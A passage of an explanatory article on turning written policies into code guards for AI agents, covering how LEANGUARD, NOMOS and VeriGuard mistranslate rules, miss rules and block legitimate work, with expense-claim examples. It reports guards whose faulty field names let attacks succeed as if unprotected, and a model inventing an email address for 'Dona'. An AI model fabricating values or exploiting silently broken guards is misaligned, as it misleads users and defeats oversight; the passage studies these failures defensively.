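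LEANGUARD can also look for a similar action that the rules allow. If an agent has spent 60 dollars of a 100-dollar budget and tries to spend 70 more, the software can suggest 40. Sankar and colleagues tried this on recorded refusals, and it found an allowed alternative for 88 of the 252 caused by a wrong value in the call. This could help a purchasing agent that hasn't bought anything yet, but it would be wrong for an expense claim, because the employee has already spent 78 dollars and the record should show that amount.

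### Errors that remain

Code doesn't remove every error. Someone still has to translate the policy into code, a model still has to extract the facts, and some rules may be left out.

NOMOS mistranslated part of an airline's policy. The policy says "Basic economy flights cannot be modified", but another passage allows basic economy customers to change cabin. NOMOS turned the first sentence into a rule blocking every use of the tool that changes both flights and cabins. In a sample of refusals, this rule had blocked 15 cabin changes. At least four were legitimate, and the rest may have broken other rules. The hand-written rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets didn't reveal it.

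An expense policy could go wrong in the same way. If a developer applies the 75-dollar limit to each receipt instead of each day, the code will always approve the 42-dollar lunch and the 36-dollar dinner, even though it compares the numbers correctly.

A mismatched field name can also disable a rule without warning. For tests with simulated office software, NOMOS produced a rule that looked for a field called "recipient", but the email tool used "recipients". The rule found nothing to check and never blocked an email. With several such rules in one set, attacks succeeded about as often as they did with no protection. A meal cap that reads "amount" when the receipt software supplies "total" could fail in the same way, unless the code stops when a value is missing.

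Fixing such a rule can make the agent complete fewer ordinary tasks if the rule is too strict. In a simulated workplace chat, Yu and colleagues corrected a rule that allowed the agent to contact only people and places the user had named. The attack success rate fell from 14.3% to zero, but the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. Many of those tasks required it to use a name or link it had found in a message.

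LEANGUARD reduced success on ordinary tasks much more in one test because the researchers let the agents read records but not change them. Success fell from 53.1% to 12.5% across seven kinds of application, but stayed at about 75% in telecoms, where the tasks rarely required changes.

Errors in extracting facts are harder to prevent. In one example from VeriGuard's instructions to the model, a user asks to email "alex@example.com" and a person named Dona, without giving Dona's address. The sample answer lists "dona@example.com" anyway. Even a guard whose code had been proved correct would then check an invented address. Similarly, if an expense reviewer misreads 6,300 yen as 5,300, the code will correctly find that 5,300 is within the cap.

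Code can catch some of these errors by checking that each extracted value appears in the original text, or that the receipt matches the card payment. Neither check would help with a judgment, such as whether a bottle of wine was part of the meal or a gift for a client.

Code can also block calls wrongly because of how it handles numbers. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls, 72 of them because of a fault in the precision of prices. Expressing prices in whole cents is meant to prevent such faults.

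Rules that nobody has translated into code are easy to overlook because no check fails when someone breaks them. NOMOS produced rules from six of the eight sections of the airline policy and eight of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Its retail rules would have caught 80.5% of the calls that the hand-written rules blocked. All three violations it let through for the airline concerned the baggage charge, which requires a calculation and which the compiled rules didn't cover. LEANGUARD's rules left out a limit on the total extra data that a telecoms customer can buy, so the software had no running total to check.

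### Finding the errors in advance

A language model that errs on 5% of claims near the cap makes mistakes on different claims at different times, whereas code with the wrong limit makes the same mistake on every claim the error affects. If a developer writes 8,500 cents instead of 7,500, the code will approve every daily total from 75.01 to 85 dollars until someone notices, and employees who discover the higher limit can spend up to it.

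But the same consistency makes the mistake easy to find. One test at 7,501 cents reveals it, and once the developer has corrected the limit, the code will handle that amount correctly every time. Testing a language model takes hundreds of varied claims, as described earlier, and the tester may need to repeat the test when the model changes. A manager who can't program can also read "at most 7,500 cents" and compare it with the policy, while nobody can inspect a language model's limit that way.

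Software can find many translation errors before anyone uses the code. NOMOS initially produced 79 candidate rules for the airline and 53 for retail, many of them duplicates. Simple checks found that 37% of the airline rules and 13% of the retail rules couldn't work as written. One retail rule required the agent to identify the customer before using any tool, including the tools for identifying customers, so no conversation could have continued. When Yu and colleagues turned the checks off in a separate trial, most of the resulting rules couldn't work.

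Other errors appear only when a company tries the rules on real cases. A telecoms policy told agents to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment. NOMOS reversed this and blocked payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues tested the reversed rule on recorded conversations that had ended well and found that it would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. A company can likewise run new code on last year's approved expense claims and review every claim it would reject. It should also review rejected claims that the code would approve, since testing approved claims won't reveal a limit that is too high.

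This method can also miss faulty rules. Yu and colleagues flagged a rule only if it blocked at least 90% of the calls to a tool. The faulty rule about cabin changes blocked fewer, and they found it only by examining individual refusals. Proofs can miss errors too. Miculicich and colleagues say users must check that the conditions in VeriGuard match what they intended, and Sankar and colleagues say their proofs don't catch errors in translating the policy. If the developer mistakenly types 8,500 in both the code and the condition, the proof will still succeed.

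The person who writes the tests should work from the policy, not the code. In the bankruptcy experiment described earlier, teams produced software that gave wrong legal advice and didn't notice. A meal cap is much simpler, and three amounts are enough to test the comparison. The tester also needs cases with two receipts on one day, a missing date, alcohol on the bill and a claim in yen. Each sentence of the policy should have a label showing whether code, a model or a person enforces it, so that unenforced rules are easy to see.
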